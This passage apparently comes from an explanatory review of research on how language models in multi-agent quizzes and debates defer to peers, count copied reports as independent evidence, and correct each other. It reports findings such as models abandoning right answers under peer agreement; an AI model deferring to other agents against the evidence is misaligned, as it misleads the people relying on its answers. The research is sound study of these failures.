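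*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) gave models a history with their peers. In its benchmark, KAIROS, a model takes part in a quiz with three to six other players. The prompt first lists four earlier questions, with the answers from the model and the other players. The players' "trust level" is the share of those questions on which they agreed with the model, from 0% to 100%.

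The history, as Song and colleagues describe it, doesn't mark which answers were correct. A KAIROS peer's trust level therefore depends on how often it agreed with the model, whether or not the answer was right, and a peer that repeated all of the model's mistakes would have a trust level of 100%. Epistemic Context Learning also didn't mark past answers as right or wrong, but its peers differed in how often they were right.

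On the new question, each peer either repeats the model's answer, gives the wrong answer that the model finds most plausible, or gives an alternative that should be easier to judge. This alternative is an implausible wrong answer if the model was right, and the correct answer if it was wrong. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B, a model from 2024, at the two extremes of trust.

| Outcome | Peers had never agreed before | Peers had always agreed before |
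|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer that peers repeated | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Kept a right answer against a plausible wrong one | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Kept a right answer against an implausible wrong one | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Corrected a wrong answer when peers gave the right one | 67.1% | 72.5% |
| Corrected a wrong answer that peers repeated | 9.2% | 2.9% |

Qwen followed its peers more when they had a history of agreeing with it, whether they were right or wrong. It gave up right answers 14 to 22 percentage points more often, but accepted corrections only 5 points more often. The peers' answers to the new question still mattered more than the history. Even when the peers had never agreed with Qwen before, it corrected two thirds of its mistakes after they gave the right answer.

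Song and colleagues also estimated how confident each model was in its answers. The history changed what the models chose, but their confidence stayed about the same across trust levels.

KAIROS comes closest to testing whether agreement without feedback makes a language model trust a source more, and the answer seems to be yes. But the extra trust may be justified. Qwen2.5-14B alone answered 55% to 72% of the questions correctly, depending on the subject, so peers who agreed with it four times had probably been right more often than peers who disagreed four times. All the players in a KAIROS quiz also have the same trust level, so the model never has to choose between a peer who agreed with it and one who didn't.

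After seeing their peers' answers, most models switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 63.1% to 48.5% on creative problems and from 55.1% to 52.9% on reasoning. The peers were right only about a third of the time, because their three behaviours were equally common and only one gives the right answer on any question. That behaviour is repeating the model's answer if the model was right, and giving the easier alternative if it was wrong. A model as accurate as Qwen would do better to ignore such peers, so the losses show that it deferred to them too much, but they aren't a fair measure of what real peers would do.

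### Copies counted as confirmations

A group of models can also become too sure of an answer just by counting a copied answer as independent support. Suppose two peers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If they work independently, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, their answer is right 84% of the time (49/58). If one copies the other, their shared answer is right only 70% of the time.

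In a debate, this mistake can turn a group's first error into a firm conclusion. Suppose three agents, each 70% accurate, answer a question independently, and two say "no" while one says "yes". If all three weigh the answers equally, they give "no" a 70% chance of being right, and the third agent switches. So far they have all reasoned correctly.

In the next round, every agent sees three answers of "no". An agent that counts these as independent raises its confidence to 93%. But the third agent switched to "no" only because the other two had said it, so the evidence is still two answers against one, and the chance that "no" is right is still 70%. The group is now unanimous and nearly certain of an answer that is wrong 30% of the time. No agent favoured its own view, but the result looks like confirmation bias from outside because the group has grown surer of what most of its members already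 thought.

In Batra's debates, groups that split two to one at first and later became unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous, compared with about 36% of groups whose members reconsidered their answers separately.

To measure how much independent evidence was left, Batra and colleagues calculated how many independent voters the three agents were worth:

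effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' errors. Three agents count as three voters if their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0) and as one if they always err together (*ρ* = 1). After twelve rounds on questions they initially disagreed on, three debating agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, while three agents that reconsidered separately counted as 1.70 to 2.10.

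Copies of one model make many of the same mistakes even without exchanging messages, which helps explain why the second figure is also below three. These mistakes should also be especially persuasive to the other copies, since Kawada and Kellis found that models readily accept the errors they typically make themselves.

Joining a majority can be reasonable, so unanimity doesn't prove that the models miscounted. To test for miscounting, researchers have to tell a model where each report came from. In Zhang and colleagues' fictional scenarios, one report appeared twice, a second speaker passed it on, or a second speaker made a separate observation. The table shows how far each step shifted the models' choices, in percentage points.

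| Model | Repeating the report | Adding a speaker who passes it on | Giving that speaker a separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.3 | 14.0 | 26.0 |

All five models responded most to new evidence, so they could largely distinguish copied reports from independent confirmation when the prompt traced each report to its origin. Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6-27B still gave copies noticeable weight.

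Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, compared models' answers with the exact Bayesian answer. Each model read six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the reports almost exactly the right weight. For example, at one level of partial dependence, three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.70 independent reports, and both models weighted them accordingly.

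Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three exact copies of a report as much weight as 2.9 independent reports. That much weight raises a 50% probability to 86%, when one report should raise it only to 65%. Telling Haiku to count each source once improved its estimates when the reports were copies but worsened them when the reports were independent. The same instruction made Opus and Sol less accurate on independent reports, because they followed it and discarded good evidence.

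Models may overlook dependence between sources when weighing evidence, even if they can recognize it when asked. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and a Qwen model on medical evidence that included two analyses of the same trial. Both models identified the shared trial in all ten comparisons. But when asked in separate calls to weigh the evidence, GPT-5.5 counted the second analysis as independent support in four out of five cases, and Qwen did so in five out of five.

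Software can remove some copies before a model sees them. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested this in a simulated news stream by showing models only one report from each chain of copies that the software detected. As a result, the share of copied falsehoods that the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points. But comparing the wording of reports detected none of the copies that language models had rephrased. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) likewise found that a tool for removing duplicates responded strongly to how reports were worded and barely to whether they had the same origin. Models in a debate constantly rephrase each other, so their repetitions would be hard to filter out this way.

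### When models correct each other

Hao and colleagues found that, in debates, a wrong model adopted a correct peer's answer more often than a right model adopted a wrong peer's answer, even after adjusting for how many peers supported the model's first answer. When models saw only their peers' answers, the rates were 33% and 24%. When they also saw their peers' reasons, the rates were 40% and 32%.

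This advantage is small compared with the effect of how many peers agree. In another test, Hao and colleagues used the known answers to control how many of four peers were right.

| Correct peers | Model's accuracy after seeing them |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

One correct peer seldom prevailed against three wrong ones. In the ordinary debates, correct majorities were rare where they would have been most useful. Among copies that kept a wrong answer when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no correct peer and only 11% had mostly correct peers.

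Making models more independent doesn't solve the problem. Hao and colleagues picked the fifth of cases in which a copy seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer, and gave those copies a prompt that encouraged independence. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Shapira and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to reduce sycophancy. A model can resist bad peers without also ignoring good ones only if it can tell them apart, for example by checking their answers or using a record of who was right before.
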